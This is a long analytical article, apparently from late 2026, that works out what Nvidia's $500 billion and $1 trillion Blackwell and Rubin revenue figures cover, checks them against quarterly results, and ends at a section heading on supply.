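Nvidia now estimates that it can earn about $25 billion from each gigawatt of Blackwell systems and about $40 billion from each gigawatt of Vera Rubin. At those rates, 10 gigawatts would be worth $250 billion to $400 billion, though much of that revenue would have come after the end of 2026, too late to count toward the total in any case.

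On the November call, Kress said Nvidia and OpenAI were still "working towards a definitive agreement". At a UBS investor conference in early December, she said they had not yet completed one, and that the $500 billion did not include the next stage of their work together. Nvidia evidently did not count its letter of intent with OpenAI as high-confidence demand.

OpenAI could still account for some of the $500 billion, even though its most publicized deal with Nvidia was not counted. Kress said in November that Nvidia was already supplying OpenAI through Microsoft Azure, Oracle and CoreWeave. Those companies' orders for racks that they rented to OpenAI would have counted like any others.

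By August 2026, Kress put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts, within a program of deployments that runs through 2030. The figure again combines existing commitments with less firm, planned ones, and most readers would need to know how much of it is planned before adding any of it to a sales forecast.

Announcements in general are a poor guide to orders. Kress said in November 2025 that the projects Nvidia had announced in the previous quarter came to 5 million GPUs, more than a third of the 14 million that Huang's October slide showed as still to ship by the end of 2026. Some of those projects were probably already counted in Huang's figure, and others would take until beyond 2026 to build.

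### Amazon's 2 million GPUs

On the August 2026 call, Kress said that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, would deploy "an additional 2 million GPUs", starting that quarter and continuing through the second quarter of fiscal 2029. She did not give the plan a dollar value or call it a purchase order.

The second quarter of fiscal 2029 ends on 30 July 2028, seven months after the end of the period covered by the $1 trillion figure. If AWS deployed the GPUs at an even pace over the two years, about 1.4 million would be running by the end of 2027 and about 600,000 would follow. A slow start would leave more for 2028. But Nvidia recognizes revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, which can be some time before the customer switches them on. Some GPUs that AWS deploys in early 2028 could therefore count toward Nvidia's 2027 revenue.

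In Kress's sentence, "additional" means in addition to the Nvidia systems that AWS already has, not in addition to the trillion. Nvidia may well have included part of the plan in its March figure as demand it expected from one of its largest customers. If so, the August announcement made that part of the trillion more certain without increasing the total.

### Which reading fits best

Kress made the clearest statements that the figures refer to revenue. GamesBeat's *Nvidia has visibility into $500B in AI chip revenue through 2026* quotes her on the November 2025 call as citing visibility to "half a trillion dollars in Blackwell and Rubin revenue". In February 2026 she compared the $500 billion with the revenue growth she expected, which makes sense only if both are revenue. In May she again used the word "revenue", this time for the $1 trillion.

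The evidence for reading the totals as orders is mainly Huang's references to purchase orders and business on the books. His words don't necessarily conflict with hers. Nvidia can expect this revenue because it has already delivered some of the goods, holds orders for more and trusts its customers' forecasts for the rest. On this reading, the total measures expected revenue, and the orders are part of the evidence for it. This would also explain why the figure includes goods already delivered, which would be odd in a count of open orders.

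A cumulative count of orders received since the start of 2025 could also include delivered goods, so their inclusion alone doesn't show whether the figure counts orders or revenue. But such a count would exclude Blackwell systems ordered in 2024 and delivered in 2025, and would include Rubin racks ordered in late 2027 for delivery in 2028. Kress's wording includes the former and excludes the latter. The October 2027 order for $10 billion of racks would therefore not count toward the trillion, however firm it was, because Nvidia would recognize the revenue in 2028.

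"Revenue", which Axios used for the $1 trillion and Bloomberg for the $500 billion, is therefore closer to what Nvidia meant than "orders" or "bookings". But "expected revenue" is more accurate for anything Nvidia had not yet delivered.

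## Which products the figures include

More is known about which products the March figure covers than about the October figure's scope, because analysts questioned Huang about the March figure. Constellation Research quotes him as saying at the investor session on 17 March 2026 that the $1 trillion excludes Feynman, Rubin Ultra, Groq products and standalone Vera processors. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Conference* lists the same four exclusions. Kumaresan (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says $1 Trillion In Blackwell And Rubin Sales* that the bank Citi also left out Hopper.

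In October, Huang had said only that the $500 billion was for Blackwell and the "early ramps of Rubin", excluding China. According to Zuhair (2025) in *NVIDIA’s CEO “Misspoke” About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin*, Nvidia's finance team then clarified that the figure covered cumulative shipments over 2025 and 2026, including networking products such as InfiniBand and NVLink.

In the table, "unknown" means that no source settles the question.

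| Product | Counted in the October figure | Counted in the March figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra | Yes | Yes | Nvidia's November 2025 call; Constellation Research |
| Rubin | Yes, the first shipments | Yes | *NVIDIA at GTC October*; Constellation Research |
| Rubin Ultra | No, due in 2027 | No | Constellation Research |
| Feynman | No, due in 2028 | No | Constellation Research |
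| Hopper, including the H20 | No | No | CRN for October; Kumaresan for March |
| Networking | Yes | Disputed, probably yes | Zuhair for October; Nellis and Cherney for the March exclusion |
| Vera processors sold alone | No, not yet on sale | No | Constellation Research; Nvidia's May 2026 call |
| Racks with Groq technology | No, not yet on sale | No | Constellation Research; Nellis and Cherney |
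| Storage racks | Unknown | Probably not | MarketBeat |
| Software sold separately | Unknown | Probably not | Kumaresan |
| Gaming cards and desktop machines | Unknown, almost certainly not | Unknown, almost certainly not | None |
| Sales to China | No | Unknown, probably none | CRN for October |

### The Ultra versions

Blackwell Ultra clearly counts as Blackwell. On Nvidia's November 2025 call, Kress said that the GB300, the Blackwell Ultra system, made up about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue in the quarter. Leaving it out of the $500 billion would have excluded most of Nvidia's Blackwell sales at the time.

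Huang excluded Rubin Ultra by name, though one would expect it to count as Rubin in the same way. The exclusion did not affect the October figure, which stopped at the end of 2026, but it could affect the March figure. If Rubin Ultra arrives in 2027 as scheduled, some customers will buy it instead of the standard Rubin, and Huang's definition would leave those sales out. Nvidia could then earn as much as it expected from its customers and still fall short of $1 trillion under that definition.

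Nobody outside the company could verify the strict count, because Nvidia doesn't publish revenue by generation. Kress did not repeat the exclusion when she confirmed the figure in May.

It is also not certain whether the figures include Rubin CPX, a planned variant for processing long inputs. Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs listed it among the excluded products in a question on the May call. Huang did not dispute the list, but he did not mention CPX in his answer.

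### The networking conflict

Nvidia's NVLink switches join the 72 GPUs inside a rack, while its InfiniBand or Ethernet equipment links many racks into one large system. Some of this networking equipment comes with the GPU rack, and customers buy the rest separately. When Nvidia (2026) announced the Vera Rubin platform on 16 March, it listed Ethernet racks separately from the GPU rack.

Nellis and Cherney reported from Huang's press conference the next day that the $1 trillion estimate does not include "the company's networking chips". This exclusion could cover even the NVLink switches included in a rack, because Nvidia's accounts at the time counted NVLink revenue as networking revenue. Kress named NVLink, InfiniBand and Spectrum-X Ethernet as the sources of the $8.2 billion in networking revenue for the quarter to October 2025.

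Most of the other evidence suggests that the trillion includes networking. Huang told analysts the same day that he had kept the scope of the earlier figure so that people could compare the two, and according to Nvidia's clarification, the earlier figure included networking. InfiniBand links racks to each other, so that clarification covered more than the switches inside them. Networking is not among the exclusions that Constellation Research quotes from the session. According to Kumaresan, Citi described the trillion as data center sales and listed language processing units (the Groq-based chips), stand-alone CPUs and Hopper as exclusions. Networking is part of data center sales, so Citi would probably have listed it too if Huang had excluded it.

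Huang's answer to Schneider in May is stronger evidence that the trillion includes at least some networking revenue. Schneider asked what might bring in revenue beyond the trillion, and Huang ranked three sources: a larger share of the leading AI developers' business, then stand-alone Vera processors, then the Groq-based racks. Nvidia expected about $20 billion from stand-alone Vera in a year, while networking had just brought in $14.8 billion in a single quarter. If all networking revenue had been outside the trillion, it would have been a much larger source than the processors Huang ranked second, and he would almost certainly have mentioned it.

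Zuhair's article gives 30% of the $500 billion as already shipped and $307 billion as still to come, but 30% shipped would leave $350 billion. The point about networking doesn't depend on that arithmetic, and Nvidia's accounts give it some support. Data Center revenue up to then was already too low to match a 30% share, and about $20 billion of it was networking. Leaving networking out would therefore make the October figure even harder to reconcile with the accounts.

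The $1 trillion therefore probably includes the networking that Nvidia sells with Blackwell and Rubin systems. Huang may have told the press conference that it excluded some separate products, such as the new Ethernet racks, and the report may have made the exclusion sound broader than he intended. This is a guess, since Nellis and Cherney paraphrase the exclusion rather than quote him. Networking revenue equaled 19% of compute revenue in the quarter to October 2025 and 25% in the quarter to April 2026. If the $1 trillion excluded networking, networking sales at those rates would add another $190 billion to $245 billion.

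### Vera processors and Groq racks

Whether a Vera processor counts toward the $1 trillion depends on how the customer buys it. Vera Rubin racks include one Vera for every two Rubin GPUs, and Huang said in May that Nvidia charges for those Veras too. They are presumably included in the figure as part of the Rubin system. Nvidia also sells Vera on its own, in a storage package with a network chip and software, and in a similar package for security.

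Kress said on the May call that the company had visibility to "nearly $20 billion in total CPU revenue this year". "Total" could have included the processors inside Vera Rubin racks, in which case part of the $20 billion would overlap with the trillion. Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked whether it did, and Huang replied, "The $20 billion is for standalone CPU." A few minutes later he told Schneider that the trillion did not include any stand-alone Vera processors. By Huang's account, the whole $20 billion is therefore in addition to the trillion. The figure covers one year, and neither he nor Kress gave one for 2027. It's unclear whether he counted the storage and security versions as stand-alone.

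According to all the accounts, the $1 trillion figure excludes the Groq-based racks, which Nvidia calls LPX. Nvidia made its deal with Groq in December 2025, so the October figure of $500 billion could not have included them either.

Huang gave analysts estimates of how much the excluded products might add, but published accounts of them differ. According to MarketBeat, he said that adding Groq chips to a quarter of AI workloads could raise spending on computing by about 25%, and that processors might add another 5%. The machine-translated transcript in Wallstreetcn's *In addition to the important GTC conference speech* (2026) gives a total of $1.25 trillion if all the orders included Groq. Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) GTC Financial Analyst Q&A summary* (2026) says Groq, CPUs and storage together could add 25–50%.

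All of these describe what would happen if customers everywhere bought the new products in the proportions that Huang recommends. They are not sales forecasts. The LPX racks generate text very quickly but handle less of it in total, so they suit premium services with relatively few customers. Huang sounded much more cautious in May, when he said he expected this kind of chip to remain "a niche product for some time to come" and that services needing it made up "a lot less than 20%" of the market.

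### Storage and software

There is less evidence about storage. Huang did not list it among the exclusions, but MarketBeat and Quartr both describe it as something that could add to the trillion, which suggests that the figure excludes the separate storage racks. The Vera Rubin GPU rack also contains BlueField-4, a processor that takes over networking, storage and security work from the CPU. Customers buy it as part of the rack, so it counts as part of Rubin.

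Huang's CNBC interview is the only indication of whether the $1 trillion includes software. Kumaresan understood him to mean that revenue from AI software and other data center products would be additional. Nvidia may still count software or support that it bundles into the price of a rack. Nobody seems to have asked whether the October figure includes software.

### Hopper and China

The October slide showed Hopper's lifetime sales separately, for comparison with Blackwell and Rubin. Excluding Hopper made little difference by then, because it supplied only about 4% of Data Center revenue in the quarter ending in October 2025, and the H20 supplied almost none.

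Huang left China out of the October figure, saying "This is just the West," according to CRN. He can't have meant that literally, because Nvidia also has large customers in Asia and the Middle East. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) reports that Nvidia had not applied for American licenses to sell its latest processors in China, because Huang thought Beijing did not want them.

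None of the accounts of the March figure quotes Huang on China, where the situation had changed slightly by then. In a podcast interview that week, which Wallstreetcn also translated, he said that Nvidia had received licenses for many Chinese customers and was restarting its supply chain. But those licenses were for the H200, a Hopper chip, which the $1 trillion figure excludes wherever Nvidia sells it.

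In May, Kress said that Nvidia had not yet earned anything from the H200 licenses and had left Chinese data center computing out of its outlook for the quarter. Since Nvidia left those sales out of a three-month outlook, it is unlikely to have assumed any Blackwell or Rubin sales in China, for which it had no licenses, over the next 21 months.

### Gaming cards and other small machines

Taken literally, "Blackwell revenue" would include a good deal of equipment used outside data centers. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 50 gaming cards use Blackwell chips, according to its chief executive's annual letter (Nvidia, 2025). The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers, also uses Blackwell, and the base station computer for mobile networks that Huang announced in the same October keynote contains a Blackwell GPU.

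Nvidia reports all of these outside Data Center. Gaming revenue was $4.3 billion in the quarter to October 2025, and Kress linked its growth to Blackwell. Nvidia counted the DGX Spark under Professional Visualization, which brought in $760 million that quarter.

Nvidia's chip count makes it very unlikely that the figures include gaming cards. The October slide put Blackwell shipments so far at 6 million GPUs. Nvidia mostly sells gaming chips to companies that make the cards, so it probably earns less than $1,000 per chip. Even at $1,000, $4.3 billion in quarterly gaming revenue would mean more than 4 million chips. Some of that revenue came from older products, but gaming cards alone would still have accounted for most or all of the 6 million within a few quarters, leaving little room for the data center chips that earned nearly all the money.

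This check can't rule out the DGX Spark, because Nvidia sells far fewer of them. But the whole category it belonged to made up little more than 1% of the company's revenue, so including it would hardly change either total. Both figures can safely be read as covering only data center products, although Nvidia did not say so in those words.

### How Nvidia counts GPUs

The figures on the October slide also imply an average price of $25,000 per GPU ($500 billion divided by 20 million GPUs). Nvidia has used the word "GPU" in two ways, so what that price covers depends on which one Nvidia meant.

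A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package is the finished component that holds one or more dies and their memory. Hopper has one die, which is nearly as large as chip-printing machines can make. Blackwell and Rubin packages each join two dies of about that size, so Nvidia can call each package either one GPU or two.

In October 2025, it was counting Rubin by the die. CRN described the coming rack as the "Vera Rubin NVL144", with 144 GPUs. By March 2026, Nvidia was calling it the NVL72. The rack still held 72 packages and 144 dies, and only the method of counting had changed. (The planned Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra has 144 GPUs on the newer count, so it really does hold twice as many packages.)

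If the 20 million are packages, a rack of 72 comes to $1.8 million. If they are dies, there are 10 million packages at $50,000 each, and a rack comes to $3.6 million.

The comparison with Hopper suggests that the Blackwell figure is per die. Huang's figures for Hopper, $100 billion from 4 million GPUs, also give $25,000 each, and a Hopper package has only one die. If the Blackwell figure were per package, Nvidia would earn no more from a package with twice the silicon, even though it now sells most of them in racks with CPUs and NVLink switches. That would contradict Huang's argument to analysts, in Wallstreetcn's translation, that customers prefer to pay a higher price for each new generation.

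Power use gives another way to estimate revenue per package. A Blackwell rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt data center could run at most about 7,700 racks, or 550,000 packages. At $25,000 a package, Nvidia would earn less than $14 billion from the site. But on the November 2025 call, Huang put Nvidia's revenue at about $30 billion for each gigawatt of Blackwell systems, or roughly $54,500 a package. The actual revenue per package would be somewhat higher, because cooling and other equipment also use some of the power.

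Huang's figures for the cost of a whole site are consistent with this. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he says a one-gigawatt "AI factory" costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including $15 billion to $17 billion for land, power and the building. That leaves $33 billion to $45 billion for computing, networking and storage from all suppliers. Nvidia's $30 billion would be two-thirds to nine-tenths of that, which is high but plausible for a company that supplies complete racks.

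The 20 million are therefore almost certainly dies, and the $25,000 is an average for one die plus its share of everything Nvidia sells with it. That average fits the price of whole systems better than the price of chips alone. It is not a list price, because it combines ordinary Blackwell with the more expensive Rubin.

Counting by the die also affects comparisons. On the October slide, Blackwell and Rubin have five times as many units as Hopper, but the ratio is 2.5 when counted in packages. In August 2026, Kress announced 2 million additional GPUs for Amazon. If Nvidia counted them by the package, as it had since at least March, they would be 4 million by the October slide's method. The counting method does not affect the dollar totals.

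### Whether the scope changed

The two figures may cover different customers. The $500 billion left out any chips that Nvidia might supply under a final agreement with OpenAI, as DIGITIMES also reported. Analysts had estimated that the deal could be worth as much as $500 billion in revenue over its life, according to Fortune (2025). None of the accounts of the March figure says whether Huang included any of that revenue. If he did, some of the increase came from business that Nvidia already knew about in October but had chosen to leave out.

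The October and March figures both appear to cover Blackwell and Rubin systems for data centers, most likely with the networking that connects them. Huang intended the two figures to cover the same products, and most of what he excluded in March was not yet on sale in October. The one serious doubt is whether the March figure includes networking. If the Reuters report is right that it doesn't, the March figure is narrower than the October one, and including networking for a fair comparison would bring it to around $1.2 trillion.

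## Revenue so far and what is left for 2027

If both of Huang's totals measure expected revenue, Nvidia's accounts should eventually show whether they were right. By November 2026, the company had reported seven of the eight quarters in fiscal 2026 and 2027 and had forecast the last one. Those results and the forecast are nearly enough to judge the $500 billion figure, and they give a fair idea of how much of the $1 trillion is left for 2027.

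### Seven quarters and a forecast

Amounts are in billions of dollars, and "est." marks an estimate.

| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Data Center | Networking (part of Data Center) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | 44.1 | 39.1 | 5.0 |
| 27 July 2025 | 46.7 | 41.1 | about 7 |
| 26 October 2025 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 8.2 |
| 25 January 2026 | 68.1 | 62.3 | 11.0 |
| **Fiscal 2026** | **215.9** | **193.7** | **over 31** |
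| 26 April 2026 | 81.6 | 75.2 | 14.8 |
| 26 July 2026 | 96.2 | 89.0 | est. 18 |
| 25 October 2026 | 115.8 | 107.6 | est. 22 |
| 31 January 2027 (forecast) | 130, plus or minus 3% | est. 121 | est. 24 |
| **Fiscal 2027** | **about 424** | **est. 393** | **est. 78** |

The totals come from Nvidia's results releases, the latest published on 17 November 2026. Some fiscal 2026 Data Center figures are calculated from growth rates in later releases. For example, Nvidia reported Edge Computing revenue of $6.4 billion in the quarter to April 2026, up 29% from a year earlier. Edge Computing revenue in the quarter to April 2025 was therefore about $5.0 billion, which leaves $39.1 billion for Data Center. This agrees with the $39 billion in *NVIDIA Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*, a summary of the call for the April 2025 quarter.

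Networking revenue is harder to track. The "about 7" for July 2025 is the full-year figure of more than $31 billion, which Kress gave on Nvidia's February 2026 call, minus the other three quarters. Nvidia's results releases no longer report networking revenue separately, so the last three entries assume that it stayed at a fifth of Data Center revenue, as in the quarter to April 2026. That share was up from 13% a year earlier, and if it has kept rising, these three estimates are too low.

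The Data Center estimate for the quarter ending in January 2027 starts from Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in total revenue and assumes the same 93% Data Center share as in the previous quarter. That forecast may well be too low. Nvidia forecast $65 billion, $78 billion, $91 billion and $108 billion for the four quarters to October 2026, and each time it reported between 4.6% and 7.3% more, above the top of its forecast range. A similar margin would bring the current quarter to between $136 billion and $139 billion. The calculations below still use $130 billion because it is the company's own number and the difference doesn't change any of the conclusions.

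Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026, its first quarter of production shipments, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*. Excluding Rubin, Data Center revenue was about $88 billion, slightly less than the previous quarter's $89.0 billion, so Rubin supplied all of the growth. Some customers may have bought Rubin instead of Blackwell, and Nvidia may have moved scarce components from Blackwell to Rubin, but this doesn't affect the test of Huang's totals, which count both generations.

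### Testing the $500 billion

The simplest test is to add up Data Center revenue from the start of fiscal 2026, which had reached about $466 billion by 25 October 2026. The forecast for the following quarter implies about $1.2 billion a day, and at that pace the total passed $500 billion around 22 November. It should be about $586 billion by the end of January 2027.

That comparison, which appears to put Nvidia $86 billion ahead, is too favorable to Nvidia. The fiscal years don't match the period Kress gave, calendar 2025 and 2026, and Data Center revenue includes products that the $500 billion leaves out.

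The dates are easier to correct. The two fiscal years include January 2027, which is outside the period and worth about $38 billion in Data Center revenue at the forecast pace. They also leave out the first 26 days of January 2025, which belong to the period. Kress said in February 2026 that the latest quarter's Data Center revenue of $62 billion was 75% higher than a year before, so revenue in the quarter containing those 26 days was about $36 billion. The missing days therefore add about $10 billion, of which Blackwell probably supplied $3 billion or a little more. With both corrections, Data Center revenue for calendar 2025 and 2026 comes to about $558 billion, and the surplus falls by a third.

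Removing Hopper revenue takes some guesswork. On Nvidia's November 2025 call, Kress put it at about $2 billion for the quarter to October 2025. It must have been higher earlier in the year, when Blackwell was still replacing Hopper. A reasonable assumption is $10 billion for the quarter to April 2025, $5 billion for the next and $2 billion for each quarter after that, or $27 billion over the two fiscal years. Revenue from stand-alone Vera processors also has to be removed. Huang expected them to bring in nearly $20 billion "this year", but Nvidia hasn't said how much of that it has delivered.

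| What counts | Fiscal 2026 and 2027 | Calendar 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All Data Center revenue | $586 billion | $558 billion |
| Without Hopper | $559 billion | $525 billion |
| Without Hopper or stand-alone Vera | $539 billion | $505 billion |
| Without Hopper or networking | $449 billion | $423 billion |

The third row is the closest to what Huang described in October, because Nvidia's finance team said the $500 billion included networking. On that definition, the company should reach its figure with about $5 billion to spare, but that margin is much too small to be reliable given the assumptions behind it. For example, if Hopper revenue was $30 billion in the first half of fiscal 2026 instead of $15 billion, the total would fall to $490 billion. It would fall a little further without the Groq-based racks, whose sales Nvidia has not disclosed. The total could also be higher, because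 Nvidia will probably beat its forecast again this quarter and the full $20 billion of Vera sales may not arrive before the end of December.

The $500 billion was therefore a good forecast, and perhaps a slightly low one. In February, Kress expected revenue growth in 2026 to exceed the growth included in the $500 billion. She was clearly right about the company's total revenue, but the excess looks modest once Hopper and the new products are excluded.

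Without networking, the total would fall nearly $80 billion short of $500 billion. Nobody at Nvidia has suggested a shortfall that large, which is further evidence that the October figure included networking.

The outcome for 2026 alone looks more impressive. The $500 billion figure from October 2025 left about $306 billion for fiscal 2027, and Data Center revenue for that year is now on course for about $393 billion. Nearly half of the difference comes from January 2027, which the October figure did not cover, and some of the rest comes from products it did not count. Analysts' average forecast for the year in October 2025 was $264.9 billion, about a third below the $393 billion now expected.

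### Does the trillion mean more than $500 billion in 2027?

Huang's two figures seem to imply a third one, for 2027 alone:

1. Blackwell and Rubin will bring in at least $1 trillion from 2025 through 2027.
2. They will bring in $500 billion in 2025 and 2026.
3. Therefore they will bring in at least $500 billion in 2027.

The $1 trillion figure doesn't imply that Nvidia must bring in at least $500 billion in 2027. That minimum would hold only if revenue for 2025 and 2026 came to no more than $500 billion, and Huang and Kress presented the $500 billion as an amount that Nvidia expected to reach and might well exceed. If the first two years bring in $560 billion, $440 billion in 2027 is enough to complete the trillion.

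Subtracting $500 billion from $1 trillion to estimate 2027 revenue mixes figures from different dates. Huang's three-year total reflects what he knew in March 2026, while his two-year total reflects what he knew in October 2025. Nvidia's expectations for 2026 rose between those dates. A valid calculation would need the company's March estimate for 2025 and 2026, which it never published.

Even before Huang announced the trillion, investors had good reason besides Kress's warnings to doubt the second premise. In February 2026, Nvidia needed $306 billion over the next four quarters to reach $500 billion. It had just forecast total revenue of $78 billion for the first of them, or about $72 billion for Data Center. Data Center revenue would then have needed to grow by a little over 4% a quarter to bring the two-year total to $500 billion. It had grown by 25% and 22% in the two most recent quarters.

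The next table replaces the $500 billion with the calendar-year totals from the previous table. It shows how much of the $1 trillion is left for 2027, and how much revenue from the same products would have to grow over 2026 to reach that amount.

| What counts | 2025 and 2026 | Left for 2027 | Growth needed over 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Data Center revenue | $558 billion | $442 billion | 19% |
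| Without Hopper | $525 billion | $475 billion | 31% |
| Without Hopper or stand-alone Vera | $505 billion | $495 billion | 44% |
| Without Hopper or networking | $423 billion | $577 billion | 99% |

Using fiscal years instead lowers the first remainder to about $414 billion. It is the easiest figure to calculate from published accounts, but it has the same faults as the $586 billion subtracted from $1 trillion to get it. It also covers only 11 months, February to December 2027, because the $586 billion already includes January and the $1 trillion runs through the end of December.

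By coincidence, the definition closest to Huang's gives a remainder of $495 billion, almost the same as the one from the faulty argument. In that argument, $500 billion is the most Nvidia could earn from Blackwell and Rubin in the first two years, and it now looks as if the company will earn about that much. But nobody could have known this in March, and the two remainders would no longer match if Hopper or Vera sales differed greatly from the estimates.

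If Nvidia's total is "at least" $1 trillion, as Huang said, then the remaining $495 billion is the least that 2027 should bring in, not a forecast for the year. Strong sales in 2026 lower this minimum without making a weak 2027 more likely. Kress left out "at least" in May, and on her wording the remainder is closer to an estimate of what Nvidia then expected.

The last row is hard to believe. If the $1 trillion excluded networking, Nvidia would have to double its Blackwell and Rubin revenue in 2027. The 75% growth it now forecasts would bring the three-year total without networking to only about $930 billion. Nvidia has grown more optimistic since March, so its target then is unlikely to have been higher than its forecast now. This argument relies on an estimate that networking makes up a fifth of Data Center revenue, but a larger share would widen the shortfall.

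### The first forecast for a full year ahead

Outsiders had to guess at Nvidia's 2027 revenue until 26 August 2026, when the company forecast that revenue in fiscal 2028 would grow by about 70%. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) quotes Huang explaining that the company wanted everyone to have "the same set of information."

Analysts' average forecast had been growth of only 44%, to about $570 billion, while Gerut calculated that Nvidia's figure implied revenue of $690 billion to $700 billion. Most of the gap came from the growth rate. The analysts' forecast implies revenue of about $396 billion in fiscal 2027, and 70% growth on that base would have given $673 billion. The remaining $20 billion or so reflects a higher estimate for fiscal 2027, after quarterly revenue beat the consensus by 4.2% (Kyal, 2026, *Nvidia postQ*).

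If Data Center supplied about 93% of the $570 billion in the analysts' lower forecast, its revenue over the three fiscal years would come to roughly $1.09 trillion. Analysts were therefore already expecting more than $1 trillion from Nvidia's data center business before the company said anything about fiscal 2028. This total covers more products than Huang's, so it doesn't prove that analysts expected Blackwell and Rubin alone to exceed $1 trillion. But it helps explain why a growth forecast was bigger news by August than another confirmation of the March figure would have been.

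Supply was the limit, so the 70% is an estimate of what Nvidia can deliver, whereas Huang had based the March figure on orders and expected demand.

### Huang's resignation and return

Twelve weeks after giving the 70% forecast, Nvidia had to defend it without Huang. He had resigned on 12 November 2026, leaving Kress as interim chief executive. Kerravala quotes the board's chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that Huang had disclosed personal behavior "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct". On the earnings call five days after the resignation, Jones said the board did not intend to bring Huang back.

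The October quarter ended before Huang left, so its results could not show whether his departure had done any damage. Investors were more concerned about the outlook. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that one of their main questions was whether Nvidia would withdraw the 70% forecast. Kress raised it to about 75%. Revenue for the quarter also beat the $109.1 billion consensus by almost $7 billion, and Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, when analysts had expected $125.1 billion. Its shares rose by more than 4% in late trading after falling for a week.

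Nvidia announced on 23 November that its board had reversed its decision and voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as president, chief executive and a director, effective immediately. According to the announcement, senior US government officials had provided input, and the board was confident that his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that he had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. Nolan (2026) notes in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that the chair had ruled out his reinstatement only days earlier.

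Kress, now back to being only chief financial officer, repeated the 75% forecast on 1 December. She told an investor conference that "everything is completely still intact", according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). Nvidia has kept the forecast through both changes of chief executive. Its full report for the October quarter was still late then, although Kress said it was nearly complete.

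### What 75% growth means in dollars

Nvidia gave the forecast as a percentage, so the dollar amount depends on fiscal 2027 revenue. Revenue was $293.7 billion in the first three quarters, and adding the $130 billion forecast for the fourth gives about $424 billion for the year. Growth of 75% would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $741 billion.

That is around $46 billion more than the middle of Gerut's range in August. Kress raised the growth forecast from 70% to 75%, which added about $21 billion. The other $25 billion comes from higher fiscal 2027 revenue and would have been added even at 70% growth. If the current quarter beats its forecast by $7 billion and the 75% growth forecast still holds, fiscal 2028 revenue rises by another $12 billion.

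EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that management attributed the higher rate to rising demand and more support from its suppliers. Because fiscal 2027 has an extra week, 75% growth in annual revenue would require average weekly revenue to rise by about 78%.

This forecast also requires growth to speed up again. At a constant rate, Data Center revenue would have to grow about 18% a quarter through fiscal 2028 to reach the implied total. It grew by 18% to 21% in each of the last three reported quarters, but the forecast for the current quarter implies growth of only about 4% after adjusting for the extra week. Nvidia usually beats its forecasts, but even if revenue this quarter reached $137 billion, the adjusted increase would be about 10%, and growth in fiscal 2028 would still have to average around 16% a quarter.

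### A three-year total near $1.3 trillion

Nvidia's forecast covers everything it sells, so comparing it with the $1 trillion requires an estimate of the Data Center portion. If Data Center revenue stays at 93% of the total, it will be about $690 billion in fiscal 2028. The share could be slightly higher because Edge Computing has been growing more slowly. If Edge Computing grows by 30%, Data Center revenue would be about $700 billion. Using the lower estimate, Data Center revenue for the three fiscal years is $194 billion, $393 billion and $690 billion, or nearly $1.28 trillion.

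It is tempting to conclude that Nvidia has raised its $1 trillion figure by more than a quarter. But the two totals cover different dates and products, and most of the apparent increase disappears when they are brought into line:

1. Data Center revenue for fiscal 2026 through fiscal 2028 is about $1,276 billion.
2. The trillion ends in December 2027, so January 2028 has to come out. With steady quarterly growth, that month would be worth about $72 billion. Adding back the missing days of January 2025 gives about $1,214 billion.
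3. Hopper sales over the whole period come to about $42 billion if they continue at $2 billion a quarter. Removing them leaves about $1,172 billion.
4. Stand-alone Vera processors would account for $40 billion if they sell as well in 2027 as Huang expected in 2026. Without them, the total is about $1,132 billion.

By this estimate, Nvidia's current outlook is about 13% above $1 trillion. The true difference is probably smaller, because Data Center revenue still includes Groq-based racks, separately sold storage systems and Rubin Ultra, which all seem to fall outside Huang's definition. Vera sales could also grow well above $20 billion in 2027.

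Rubin Ultra is the largest unknown. If it arrives on schedule and supplies a fifth of Data Center revenue in calendar 2027, it would account for about $130 billion. Subtracting that would bring the total back to almost exactly $1 trillion. This would hardly disappoint Nvidia, which would have sold the newer chip instead of the standard Rubin. But it means the growth forecast is little help in judging whether the company will meet the March figure on its strictest definition.

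On the broader definition, with steady quarterly growth, Nvidia's cumulative Data Center revenue since late January 2025 would reach $1 trillion around the start of October 2027, well before the deadline.

The growth forecast can be used to calculate a useful estimate of Nvidia's future data center revenue, but the company has not endorsed the $1.28 trillion figure or said how much of the $741 billion it expects from Blackwell and Rubin.

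Nvidia does not appear to have restated the $1 trillion figure since 20 May 2026, when Kress expressed full confidence in it, and she has not withdrawn it. Nvidia's August results release does not mention the figure. When Rasgon of Bernstein raised it on that day's earnings call, Huang gave no new total. Accounts of the November call and of Kress's remarks on 1 December include the 75% growth forecast but no update to the $1 trillion.

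## How firm the remaining sales are

On the definition closest to Huang's, Nvidia needs about $495 billion in revenue from Blackwell and Rubin in 2027 to reach $1 trillion. Its growth forecast implies about $627 billion from the same products, so sales could fall about $132 billion short of that and still complete the total. Nvidia still has to build the systems, and export rules have to permit the sales. Its customers need buildings, electricity and enough money to buy the systems, preferably with little of that money coming from Nvidia.

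### Can Nvidia build enough?

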